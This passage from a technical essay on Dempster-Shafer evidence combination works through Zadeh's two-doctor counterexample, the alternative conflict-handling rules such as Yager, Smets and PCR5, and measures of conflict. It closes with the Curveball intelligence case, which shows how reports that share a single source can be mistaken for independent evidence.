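| | Good sample: tumour (0.5) | Contaminated sample: whole list (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working scanner: meningitis or concussion (0.8) | conflict, 0.4 | meningitis or concussion, 0.4 |
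| Broken scanner: whole list (0.2) | tumour, 0.1 | whole list, 0.1 |

K is 0.4, so we divide the other three products by 0.6. This leaves 0.67 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.17 on {tumour} and 0.17 on the whole list. Belief in a tumour is 17%, and its plausibility is 33%.

The division makes sense here because a working scanner and a good sample can't give contradictory results. At least one must have failed, so we rule out the case in which neither did, and the chance that the scanner was working falls from 80% to 67%.

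### Zadeh's patient

Zadeh's patient has the same three possible conditions. Dr A assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. Dr B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Neither doctor assigns any mass to the whole list of conditions.

| | Dr B: concussion (0.99) | Dr B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A: meningitis (0.99) | conflict, 0.9801 | conflict, 0.0099 |
| Dr A: tumour (0.01) | conflict, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

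The conflicting mass, K, is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Only the tumour has any mass left, and dividing that 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although each doctor gave it only a 1% chance. Zadeh blamed the division, because it leaves no sign of the disagreement in the result.

*DSmT* (Dezert and Smarandache, 2006) shows that Dempster's rule gives the tumour a mass of 1 whenever both doctors give it a positive mass, however small. If both gave it one in a million, the combined mass would still be 1. If both gave it zero, the rule would have to divide zero by zero. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* (2004), an earlier paper by the same researchers, lists many cases like this last one, in which the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result.

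The zeros that the doctors give each other's diagnoses matter far more. Suppose each doctor moves 0.01 from their own favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's. Dr A's masses for meningitis, concussion and tumour are then 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and Dr B's are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The products are 0.0098 for meningitis, 0.0098 for concussion and 0.0001 for a tumour, which add up to 0.0197. The tumour's share is 0.0001/0.0197, or about 0.5%, down from 100%, even though both doctors still give a tumour the same mass as before.

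| Mass each doctor gives the other's diagnosis | K | Tumour after combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.99988 | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 34% |
| 0.001 | 0.9979 | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.9803 | 0.5% |

Dubois and Prade (1985) pointed out early on, in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, that the rule can treat a zero and a very small number very differently. Lowering the mass each doctor assigns to the other's diagnosis from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the combined belief in a tumour from 34% to 83%. K barely changes over the whole table, so this sensitivity can't be seen from K.

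### The same answers from ordinary probability

When each mass is assigned to a single condition rather than a set of conditions, a mass function is a probability distribution, and Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales them. This is the same calculation as upco, which therefore also gives the tumour a probability of 100% for Zadeh's patient and 0.5% when 0.01 replaces the zeros. Geometric pooling also makes the tumour certain when the zeros are kept. All multiplying rules share this veto effect of zeros, so Zadeh's example isn't an objection to Dempster-Shafer theory in particular.

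*Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* gives two conditions for Dempster's rule and Bayesian combination to agree: all the masses must be on single answers, and the prior must be uniform or absent. Zadeh's zeros produce certainty with any prior that gives all three diagnoses some chance, but the prior matters once we replace the zeros.

Suppose both doctors started from a prior of 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for a tumour, and examined separate evidence. Multiplying their probabilities counts this prior twice, so we divide by it once. Meningitis and concussion each get 0.0098/0.495 = 0.0198, and the tumour gets 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The total is 0.0496, so the tumour's probability is 0.01/0.0496, or about 20%.

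That is twenty times what either doctor gave it, and it is correct under these assumptions. Neither doctor found any evidence against a tumour, since both left it at 1%. But Dr A found strong evidence against concussion and Dr B strong evidence against meningitis, so a tumour becomes more likely when their evidence is combined. Two doctors who both think something unlikely can have evidence that together makes it fairly likely. Averaging their opinions would still give 1%, which is probably what most people expect when they first see the example.

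### What the rule takes for granted

Certainty is also the right answer to Zadeh's original problem if we take the zeros literally. Suppose Dr A has a test that can't miss a concussion, Dr B has one that can't miss meningitis, and both tests come back negative. Of the three possible conditions, only a tumour is left. Daniel (2010), in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, accepts the result for this reason, provided both doctors are reliable and their evidence is independent.

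*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson, 1993) explains Shafer's own justification for the rule, which uses secret messages. A sender picks a code at random and uses it to encode a true statement. The receiver knows the probability of each code but not which one was picked, so the receiver decodes the message with every code in turn. In Zadeh's case, Dr A's message decodes to "meningitis" with a code that had a 99% chance of being picked and to "tumour" with a code that had a 1% chance. Dr B's message decodes to "concussion" or "tumour", with the same chances. Both statements are true by assumption, which rules out every combination except the one in which both senders picked the 1% code, even though the chance of that was only 1 in 10,000.

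Real diagnoses aren't much like Shafer's story, in which a message is always true and only its meaning is uncertain. A doctor's 99% usually accounts for the chance of having misjudged the case. Wilson says it is often very hard to judge whether real evidence resembles random codes, and whether the codes would be independent.

Wilson offers a different justification, based on requirements that any rule should meet. Each source has several possible cases, such as a working or a broken scanner, and a combination rule must give a probability to every joint case. Wilson requires that a joint case get zero probability if its parts contradict each other or if a source gave its part zero.

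Wilson also makes two assumptions. The first is that ruling out a case has the same effect whether we do it before or after combining the sources. Suppose we learn that the laboratory did contaminate the blood sample. If we correct the blood test first and then combine, we get 0.8 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.2 on the whole list. If we combine first, the remaining products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The second assumption is that if one source has two possible cases, and all the other sources are certain and contradict neither case, adding those sources leaves the probabilities of the two cases unchanged. Wilson proves that Dempster's rule is the only one that satisfies all four requirements.

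For Zadeh's patient, however, the constraint on contradictions determines the result by itself. Three of the four joint cases are contradictory, so any rule that obeys the constraint must give all the probability to the fourth, the tumour. Anyone who rejects this result has to add another case, in which a doctor is wrong.

Wilson admits that it is unclear when the proof's assumption about ruling out cases should hold. Wilson also mentions having argued earlier that the rule is unreasonable for some sources that put all their mass on single answers, as Zadeh's doctors do, but still thinks that Shafer answered Zadeh convincingly.

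Daniel stresses that the sources must also be independent, even when they agree. If a physician takes two X-rays in one session because the first may be blurred, the second adds little or nothing. Suppose each X-ray puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on the whole list. Dempster's rule raises the belief in meningitis to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, which is false confidence even though the X-rays do not conflict (K = 0). Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, likewise notes that in practice the bodies of evidence are not always distinct, though the rule requires them to be.

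### Haenni's repairs and the objection to them

The computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh had modelled the doctors badly. According to Dezert and Smarandache, Haenni suggested two better models, one of which allows a patient to have more than one condition. Meningitis and concussion then don't contradict each other, and 0.9801 of the mass goes to the patient having both.

The other model allows for unreliable doctors. Haenni discounts both by 20%, which moves a fifth of each doctor's mass to the whole list. Dr A now gives meningitis 0.792, a tumour 0.008 and the whole list 0.2, and Dr B does the same with concussion in place of meningitis. K drops to 0.64, and Dempster's rule gives:

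| Set | Combined mass |
|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.440 |
| Concussion | 0.440 |
| Tumour | 0.009 |
| Whole list | 0.111 |

The belief in a tumour is 0.9% and its plausibility is 12%. This looks like a sensible summary of what the doctors told us. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, build a general method from the same idea. They stress that a model of a source should represent what we know about it, which may differ from how it behaves.

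Dezert and Smarandache object that Haenni solved a different problem. In Zadeh's example, the diagnoses exclude each other and the doctors are fully reliable, so neither of Haenni's repairs applies. They are right, but the original problem already has an answer. If the doctors are fully reliable, the patient has a tumour. Haenni's second repair shows what happens when the doctors are not fully reliable.

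Dezert and Smarandache's replacement example supports Haenni's argument. To prevent any overlap between the answers, they replace the three conditions with three kinds of whole number: multiples of 3, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and numbers that leave a remainder of 2. If one reliable calculation showed that a number doesn't leave a remainder of 1, and another showed that it isn't a multiple of 3, everyone would conclude that the remainder is 2. The same certainty seems absurd with doctors because we know that doctors make mistakes.

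Dezert and Smarandache also put a case to Haenni at a conference. One source assigns 0.99 to A, the other assigns 0.99 to B, and both assign the remaining 0.01 to {C, D}. Dempster's rule then assigns all the mass to {C, D}. Haenni replied that each source had ruled out the other's leading hypothesis, so only {C, D} remained. Dezert and Smarandache answer that this confuses objective probability with the subjective probability people express in reports. They have a point about what people mean when they leave something out of a report, but that is a reason to be careful when turning a report into masses, which was Haenni's original complaint about Zadeh.

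They also ask why the chance that each doctor is unreliable should be 20% rather than 15% or 22%, and say that Haenni gave no reason. The choice hardly matters for this patient, since the belief in a tumour rounds to 0.9% with all three figures. Even if the chance is only 1%, the belief is 1.5%. The exact figure becomes important when the doctors are nearly infallible. If the chance that each is unreliable is 1 in 10,000, the belief in a tumour is 34%.

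Dezert and Smarandache add that conflict doesn't prove unreliability. One professor may call a student very good while another calls him or her very bad, and both are right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. But these professors are answering different questions, as the web pages about Toyota were.

Daniel suggests that the doctors may instead be reliable, but that whoever wrote down their opinions misunderstood them. One might have meant 0.89 for concussion, 0.01 for a tumour and 0.10 for the whole list. The other might have meant 0.80 for meningitis, 0.01 for a tumour, 0.05 for {meningitis, tumour} and 0.14 for the whole list. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.550, meningitis 0.353 and a tumour 0.013, with the rest on larger sets. The conflict K is still 0.77, so the rule can give reasonable results even when the conflict is severe.

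### A source that dictates the result

Tchamova and Dezert think Zadeh's example is too easy to dismiss, because a defender can say that nobody should use the rule when the conflict K is so high. They constructed a case in which the same problem appears at any level of conflict.

Their example uses the same three conditions. A neurologist puts 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on {meningitis, concussion}. A radiologist puts 0.9 on a tumour, 0.05 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.05 on the set of all three conditions. Both of the neurologist's sets exclude a tumour, so K is 0.9. The remaining products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for meningitis and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for {meningitis, concussion}. Dividing by 1 − K = 0.1 gives 0.7 and 0.3, the neurologist's original values.

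Suppose the radiologist instead puts only 0.1 on a tumour, 0.5 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.4 on the whole list. K is 0.1, the products are 0.63 and 0.27, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.7 and 0.3 again. The radiologist has no influence on the result in either case, even though both doctors are supposed to be equally reliable. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of a source.

One defence of the rule is that the neurologist has excluded a tumour. Once we accept this, all that remains of the radiologist's opinion is that the patient has meningitis or concussion. We already know that, so it is reasonable that the opinion changes nothing. Tchamova and Dezert reject this defence because the neurologist excluded the tumour from partial knowledge, and the radiologist may know something the neurologist doesn't.

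A neurologist's knowledge may be partial, but the masses in the example don't express that. A neurologist who might be wrong should leave some mass on the whole list of diagnoses. If we move 10% of the neurologist's mass there, the radiologist who gave a tumour 0.9 raises the belief in it to 47%, while the one who gave it 0.1 raises it to only 1%. The neurologist no longer determines the result alone, and the rule is unchanged.

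Tchamova and Dezert go further and claim to prove that the whole theory is contradictory. They argue that a source that excludes an answer has access to absolute truth, so two sources that together exclude every answer would hold contradictory absolute truths, which the rule can't handle. But the contradiction is in the inputs. Two sources that together exclude every answer on a complete list can't both be reliable, so an undefined result is better than a confident one. Wilson's constraints apply only to sources that share at least one possible answer, and Wilson notes that they would otherwise be inconsistent.

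Dezert, Wang and Tchamova (2012) make a milder criticism that is easier to accept. In *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, they conclude that the rule suits only certain situations, which still need to be clearly identified. Daniel's conditions largely identify them.

### Can a circuit refute a rule of inference?

Dezert, Tchamova and Han (2015), in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. Their "Z-box" has three LEDs, labelled A, B and C, and two sub-circuits that share a 6-volt battery. They tuned one sub-circuit to send 32.5 milliamps through A, nothing through B and 3.6 milliamps through C. These are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 of the total current, which match Dr A's figures in a common version of Zadeh's example. The other sends nothing through A, 32.5 milliamps through B and 3.6 milliamps through C, to match Dr B's figures.

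With both sub-circuits on, the currents were 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule would have assigned the entire share to lamp C. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule does not match how the two sources combine in nature. Their combined figures came from a circuit simulator, but nobody is likely to dispute them, since anyone could predict them by adding the currents from each sub-circuit.

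The circuit doesn't prove Dempster's rule wrong, because it was built to add. It adds two sets of currents and divides by the total, which gives the average of the two distributions when the totals are equal. Dezert and colleagues themselves note that the result matches simple averaging. Other devices, such as colour filters, multiply. Suppose one filter lets through 90% of red light, no green and 10% of blue, and another lets through no red, 90% of green and 10% of blue. If white light passes through both, only blue comes out, just as Dempster's rule puts everything on the tumour, though this doesn't prove the rule right either.

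The circuit also differs from the medical example because switching on the second sub-circuit changes the fact in question, how bright the lamps are, while a second doctor's opinion doesn't change what is wrong with the patient. Dezert and colleagues set aside the question of what the masses mean, but we can't tell whether the two examples pose the same problem without answering it.

Researchers could collect cases in which two doctors disagreed in this way, wait for the true diagnoses and count the tumours. This would test Dempster's rule together with the assumption that such doctors are never wrong. If few of the patients had tumours, the assumption would be the more likely source of the error.

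### Which criticisms survive?

Several of the complaints disappear once the sources are treated as fallible. If each source puts some mass on the whole list, K can't reach 1, so the rule always gives a result. No source can rule out an answer completely or decide the result alone. Zadeh's tumour stays improbable unless we treat the doctors as almost infallible.

Zadeh's complaint about the division is still partly right. After the 20% discount, the combined masses are 0.440, 0.440, 0.009 and 0.111, but a single undecided doctor could have reported the same four numbers with no conflict. When the two reports are combined, the probability that each doctor is reliable falls from 80% to 44%, and this can't be seen from the masses on the diagnoses. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore report the conflict, K, as well.

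K can be high even when sources agree, so it isn't a pure measure of disagreement. If two doctors both give each of the three conditions a mass of 1/3, they agree exactly, yet K is 2/3 because the conditions exclude each other and six of the nine equal products fall on pairs that don't match.

Wang (1994), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, considers a long series of independent reports, each giving weak support for or against a hypothesis whose true chance is the proportion of reports in its favour. He shows that repeated use of Dempster's rule drives the belief towards 0, 0.5 or 1, and usually not towards that proportion. This criticism does not depend on zeros or infallible sources.

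For example, suppose each report assigns a belief of 0.1 to one side and leaves 0.9 uncommitted. After 60 reports in favour and 40 against, the belief in the hypothesis is 89%. After 600 in favour and 400 against, it is within one in a billion of certainty, although the share of reports in favour is still 60%.

Whether this is a fault depends on the hypothesis. If we want to know how often a machine fails, 60% is the sensible estimate and near certainty is absurd. But if the hypothesis is a fixed fact, such as whether this patient has meningitis, a 600 to 400 split among independent reports would be overwhelming evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the same kind of answer, as it did for the altimeters that split 11 to 9. So Wang has shown that the rule can't be used to estimate a frequency in this way, but not that it is wrong about fixed facts.

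Even for a fixed fact, leaving more mass uncommitted in each report only slows the approach to certainty. It doesn't protect against a shared fault, as in the worthless batch of altimeters.

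## What do the alternatives to Dempster's rule do with conflict?

Dempster's rule discards the conflict mass, K, and scales up the rest. For a yes/no question, Tammet and colleagues compare this to drawing the state of both sources at random, and drawing again whenever they contradict each other. With Zadeh's patient, we would throw away 9,999 of every 10,000 draws. Most alternatives keep the contradictory cases, but where they put them depends on what they assume about the sources.

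### Weakening the reports first

Shafer's own remedy keeps Dempster's rule and changes its inputs. If a source is reliable with probability α, discounting replaces its masses with:

m′(A) = α × m(A), for every set A except the whole list

m′(whole list) = 1 − α + α × m(whole list)

Haenni's second repair of Zadeh's example used a reliability of α = 0.8. (Some authors use α for the doubt instead, which is worth checking before copying a formula.) Discounting assumes that an unreliable source gives no information, so a source that is usually wrong needs a different correction, because its reports are quite informative.

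Finding α is the hard part. Martin suggests estimating it from a confusion matrix, a table of the answers a source has given for each true answer. Without such a record, he proposes α = (1 − C^λ)^(1/λ), where C is the source's conflict with the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and the analyst chooses λ. Zadeh's doctors each have C = 0.99 on the distance measure Martin prefers. Setting λ to 2 gives each doctor a reliability α of 0.14, and setting it to 1 gives 0.01.

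### Moving the conflict mass

Philippe Smets leaves K on the empty set, which contains none of the listed answers. He assumes that both sources are reliable, so a contradiction suggests that the true answer is missing from the list. To make a decision, he divides the mass on each non-empty set equally among its members, which gives the pignistic probability. In *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), Martin, Osswald and colleagues call it a compromise between belief, which is pessimistic, and plausibility, which is often too optimistic. But the formula also divides by 1 − K, so the tumour in Zadeh's example returns to 100% at the decision stage.

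Ronald Yager moved K to the whole list. He kept the assumption that the list is complete and treated the contradictory part of the evidence as worthless. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade kept more of that evidence by assuming that both sources are right when they are compatible and at least one is right when they aren't. If one doctor names meningitis and the other names concussion, their rule assigns the product of the two masses to {meningitis, concussion}.

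Smarandache and Dezert's *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* defines Catherine Murphy's rule as the average of the masses. Averaging amounts to picking one source at random and believing it.

Proportional conflict redistribution, or PCR5, returns each contradictory product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, give this formula for two sources:

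m(X) = P(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ]

P(X) is the total of the products whose overlap is X, before the conflict is divided, and the sum runs over every set Y that is incompatible with X. Suppose one doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis, another puts 0.3 on concussion, and both leave the rest on a list of just these two conditions. The conflicting product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Meningitis gets two-thirds of it, or 0.12, and concussion gets 0.06, so the final masses are 0.54 on meningitis, 0.18 on concussion and 0.28 on the list. The rule thus treats a source's commitment as a measure of how likely it is to be right, which favours overconfident sources.

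For Zadeh's patient, the rules give:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Meningitis or concussion | Whole list | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% discount, then Dempster | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 |
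| Murphy (average) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dubois and Prade's rule also puts 0.0099 on each of the two pairs that include a tumour.

The last two rows no longer show that the doctors disagreed, though they probably look the most sensible. A low figure for the tumour can also be wrong. In the earlier version where the doctors' separate evidence raised the tumour's probability to about 20%, PCR5 gives it less than 0.1%.

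### What each rule costs

Suppose five doctors each put 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on concussion. They agree exactly, yet the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.884 | 0.116 | none |
| PCR5, adding one doctor at a time | 0.722 | 0.278 | none |
| Murphy (average) | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.912 on meningitis or concussion |
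| Yager | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.912 on the whole list |
| Smets | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.912 on the empty set |

If the doctors examined separate evidence and the two conditions were equally likely beforehand, Dempster's 88% is correct. PCR5 moves towards it slowly, and the average doesn't move at all. If the doctors all read the same chart, the average is correct and Dempster's rule produces false confidence. The bottom three rules treat each doctor's uncertainty as disagreement between the doctors, and the problem gets worse with more doctors.

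Some researchers use a second version of Murphy's rule, which uses Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself once for each source after the first. In this example it gives 88% again, so it reinforces agreement quickly but relies on the sources being independent as much as Dempster's rule does.

Rules that keep conflict as indecision can also become too vague to use. In the earlier example of a scan that ruled out a tumour and a blood test that pointed to one, Dempster's rule leaves 0.17 on the whole list, while Dubois and Prade's rule leaves 0.5. The more cautious disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is reliable, and joins the two sets even when they are compatible. It would put everything on the whole list, which is the same result as running neither test.

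All the rules in the table except Dempster's and Smets's depend on the order in which we add the sources. Suppose a third doctor gives the same opinion as Dr A, so two doctors favour meningitis and one favours concussion. Yager's rule gives meningitis 0.99 if we combine Dr A and Dr B first and then add the third doctor. If we first combine the two who agree and then add Dr B, it gives meningitis nothing and assigns 0.98 to the whole list. PCR5 gives meningitis 0.83 in the first order and 0.51 in the second. A running average has the same problem, unless the program keeps count of the sources it has already included.

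Yager's rule gives the same result whatever the order of the sources if you store the products and move K only after the last source has reported. But all except a millionth of the mass then goes to the whole list, and the two-to-one majority disappears.

Averaging also fails when a source has no information. Suppose one doctor assigns 0.9 to meningitis and another assigns all belief to the full list of diagnoses, without favoring any of them. The average lowers meningitis to 0.45, while Dempster's rule, Yager's rule and PCR5 correctly leave it at 0.9. Smarandache and Dezert found the same fault in PCR1, an early version of their own rule, and called it a "severe drawback".

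Computing time limits which rules can be used with many sources. Dubois and Prade's rule and the many-source version of PCR5 track each contradictory combination. Twenty sources that each put mass on three sets produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Zhou, Martin and Pan, in *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources*, avoid this by grouping the sources that support the same set, combining each group, and discounting small groups more heavily than large ones. They assume at least half the sources are reliable, so the method can't help when most of them share an error.

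### Why K is a poor measure of disagreement

K can be high for identical reports, as it was for the two doctors who spread their mass evenly over three conditions. With ten conditions, it would be 0.9. Suppose instead that one doctor puts 0.7 on meningitis, another puts 0.7 on concussion, and both leave 0.3 on the whole list. These doctors disagree, but K is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Martin calls a report's conflict with itself auto-conflict, and notes that it never decreases as we combine more copies of the report. Even so, *FNBT* (2025) presents K as the degree of disagreement, and *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) takes a higher K to imply stronger disagreement.

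*How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) describes Weiru Liu's two-part measure of conflict. The first part is K. The second is the distance between the sources' pignistic probabilities, which Liu defines as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Sources count as conflicting only if both numbers are high.

| Pair of sources | K | Distance |
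|---|---|---|
| Identical, spread evenly over three conditions | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.7 on meningitis against 0.7 on concussion | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Certain of meningitis against knowing nothing | 0 | 0.67 |
| Zadeh's doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Checking both numbers avoids the false alarms that each gives alone. The first pair has a high K even though its sources agree. The sources in the third pair would bet differently, but only because one has no evidence, so it doesn't contradict the other. The measure still needs thresholds for "high", and Lefèvre and Elouedi argue that K does not adequately express conflict.

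Martin prefers to measure conflict with a single number, and lists five properties it should have. For example, it should be zero when two reports are identical or when one is a vaguer version of the other. His formula multiplies the distance between two mass functions by one minus the degree to which one includes the other. He offers a strict and a lenient definition of inclusion, but the lenient one has a serious flaw. If either source assigns any mass to the whole list, all of the other's sets fit inside that list, so the conflict is zero. A 1% discount would therefore reduce the conflict between Zadeh's doctors to zero. Martin acknowledges that researchers don't agree on how to measure conflict.

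### Keeping conflict as an alarm

Smets wanted the mass on the empty set to warn users that something was wrong, but with enough sources the warning is always on. Lefèvre and Elouedi's solution is to mix his rule with Dempster's:

m(A) = D × m_Smets(A) + (1 − D) × m_Dempster(A)

D is the largest distance between any two of the sources. If all the sources agree, D is zero and no mass remains on the empty set. In one of their examples, five similar sources each put 0.5 to 0.6 on the first of three answers. Smets's rule leaves 0.93 on the empty set and theirs leaves 0.11. Adding a sixth source that contradicts the others raises Smets's figure only to 0.99 but theirs to 0.56, which makes theirs a much more useful warning of conflict.

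The mass on the empty set signals conflict but doesn't improve the answer. Smets's masses on the non-empty sets are Dempster's multiplied by 1 − K, so mixing the two rules leaves the proportions among those masses unchanged. In the same example, the sixth source gives the first answer no mass, and more than 99% of the mass outside the empty set goes to the third answer, which none of the first five sources preferred. For Zadeh's patient, Smets's rule puts 0.99 on the empty set and 0.01 on the tumour.

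Lefèvre and Elouedi leave the user to decide what to do about the odd source, which may be a broken sensor or the only sensor with a clear view of a target that an obstacle hides from the rest. Users would also have to work out how many sources disagree with the rest, because D depends only on the two sources that are furthest apart. In a simulation with 20 sources in two groups, D was as high when one source disagreed with the other 19 as when the sources were evenly split.

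### The supply of new rules

Smarandache and Dezert point out that infinitely many rules are possible, because a rule can keep the compatible products and divide K among the sets using any weights that add up to 1. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) observes that most variants still rely on the interpretation behind Dempster's rule. They change the arithmetic without giving a new account of what the sources are doing.

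*A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (He, 2025) offers one such rule. It weights each source by its entropy, a measure of how undecided its report is, uses the weighted reports to redistribute K, and then applies Dempster's rule. The paper tests it on Zadeh's patient, three small invented examples, one set of reports based on measurements of irises, and one machine fault case.

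For Zadeh's patient, it gives meningitis and concussion 0.4999 each and a tumour 0.0002. He considers this far better than the results of the other methods, but the second version of Murphy's rule, which is much simpler, gives the same three figures. The weights have no effect here because the two doctors are equally decided. When sources are not equally decided, the weights can make the result worse. A source that reports 0.99 and 0.01 would get 71% of the weight against a source that reports 0.6 and 0.4, whatever their track records.

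In the other examples, He largely treats a higher figure for the leading answer as better performance. The new rule gives one iris species 98% where Dempster's rule gives 85%, and He counts this as a significant improvement. A single case can't show which figure is better calibrated, and preferring the higher one will tend to favour rules that produce false confidence. He had set aside ten flowers of each species and could easily have classified them all and counted the errors.

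Florea and colleagues used a more realistic test. They simulated 25 reports from a sensor that was wrong 30% of the time, and asked several rules to identify one target among 135. All the rules chose the right one. Dempster's rule gave it nearly all the probability, while PCR5 and Dubois and Prade's rule also gave a high probability to a target that differed by a single radar emitter. They preferred these less confident results, but the near certainty from Dempster's rule was correct in this run, and they would have needed many more runs to find out how often it was wrong.

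### Choosing the assumption first

The rules rest on different assumptions about the sources, so Martin recommends identifying the assumptions one can defend and then choosing a rule that matches them. If the list of possible answers may be incomplete, Smets's rule is a candidate. If at least one source is right but nobody knows which, the disjunctive rule fits. If sources share evidence, the suitable choices are averaging and the cautious rule, which avoids counting the same evidence twice.

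In *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, Pichon, Destercke and Burger turn this advice into a procedure for cases where little is known about the sources. They describe each source by whether it is relevant (knows something about the question) and whether it is truthful. We accept the report of a source that is both, and we learn nothing from an irrelevant one. If a source is relevant but lying, the opposite of its report is true, so if a lying doctor says "meningitis", the patient has one of the other two conditions.

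The analyst begins with the strongest assumption, that every source is relevant and truthful, and combines the reports by Smets's rule. They then check the result's consistency, which is the plausibility of the most plausible single answer. If this is below a threshold (Pichon and colleagues suggest 0.8), the analyst weakens the assumption, for instance to "all but one of the sources are relevant", and tries again. Weaker assumptions never lower the consistency but make the answer vaguer, so the analyst stops at the first one that passes.

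For Zadeh's patient, assuming that both doctors are relevant gives a consistency of 0.0001. Assuming that at least one is relevant raises it to 0.99, which passes. The combined masses are then the same as under Dubois and Prade's rule, with 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion". The user also learns which assumption was needed, which the masses alone don't show.

Pichon and colleagues applied the method to a nuclear safety exercise in which ten teams used computer codes to estimate a peak temperature in a reactor test. They divided the range from 592 to 1,228 degrees into six equal intervals. The consistency was 0.19 assuming all ten teams were right, 0.81 assuming nine were, and 1 assuming eight were. The two most plausible intervals covered 910 to 1,122 degrees. An engineer can understand "these results are fully consistent if eight of the ten teams are right" without knowing about mass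 functions.

The result still depends on which assumptions the analyst tries. In another example from Pichon and colleagues, three sources disagree. Assuming that two of the three are relevant gives the first answer a belief of 6%, while gradually discounting the sources, the least trusted fastest, gives it 26%. They also doubt that anyone could systematically compare their approach with rules like PCR5, because the two rest on different assumptions. But where the true answers eventually become known, researchers could at least check the assumptions, for example by counting how often one of two conflicting sources was right.

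Consistent estimates can also all be wrong. If all ten teams had made the same mistake in modelling the reactor, their estimates could have passed at the first step, and the procedure would have accepted all ten as reliable.

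## What if the sources share information?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied largely on reports of mobile laboratories, and almost all of those reports came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. According to the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq, a foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed on what he said, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency then sent out almost 100 reports from him in under two years.

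Three other informants supplied one report each about mobile laboratories, and analysts took these as corroboration of Curveball's account. The agency declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, and analysts started using it again two months later. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the fabricator before he told the United Nations in February 2003 that Curveball's account "has been corroborated by other sources" (quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*). Another of the three informants withdrew his story in October 2003.

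Analysts also checked some of Curveball's details and found buildings where he had said they were. A CIA official objected that this only showed he had been there, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public sources. Suppose a truthful witness would describe the buildings correctly 95% of the time, and a liar who had visited them would do so 90% of the time. A correct description is then almost no evidence that the witness is truthful, because its likelihood ratio is only 95/90, or 1.06. A satellite image provided a more useful check, showing a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set the image aside, speculating that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive them.

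Other confirmations also led back to Curveball. Several intelligence services judged his core reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were all judging the same informant. After the invasion, the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence of the programme. Curveball was shown photographs and said parts of the trailers resembled the laboratories he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

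Weak reports can seem overwhelming when people count repetitions as new evidence. A hundred independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would multiply the odds by almost 14,000. If the other 99 only repeat the first, the correct factor is 1.1. The commission noticed the same danger in the president's daily briefings, where a steady run of reports from one source "gives an impression of confirming evidence".

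Informants can share an error without copying each other. The CIA found no evidence that the exile group behind the known fabricator had directed the informant Curveball. But the analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they were less skeptical of any story that fit this belief.

### The effective number of sources

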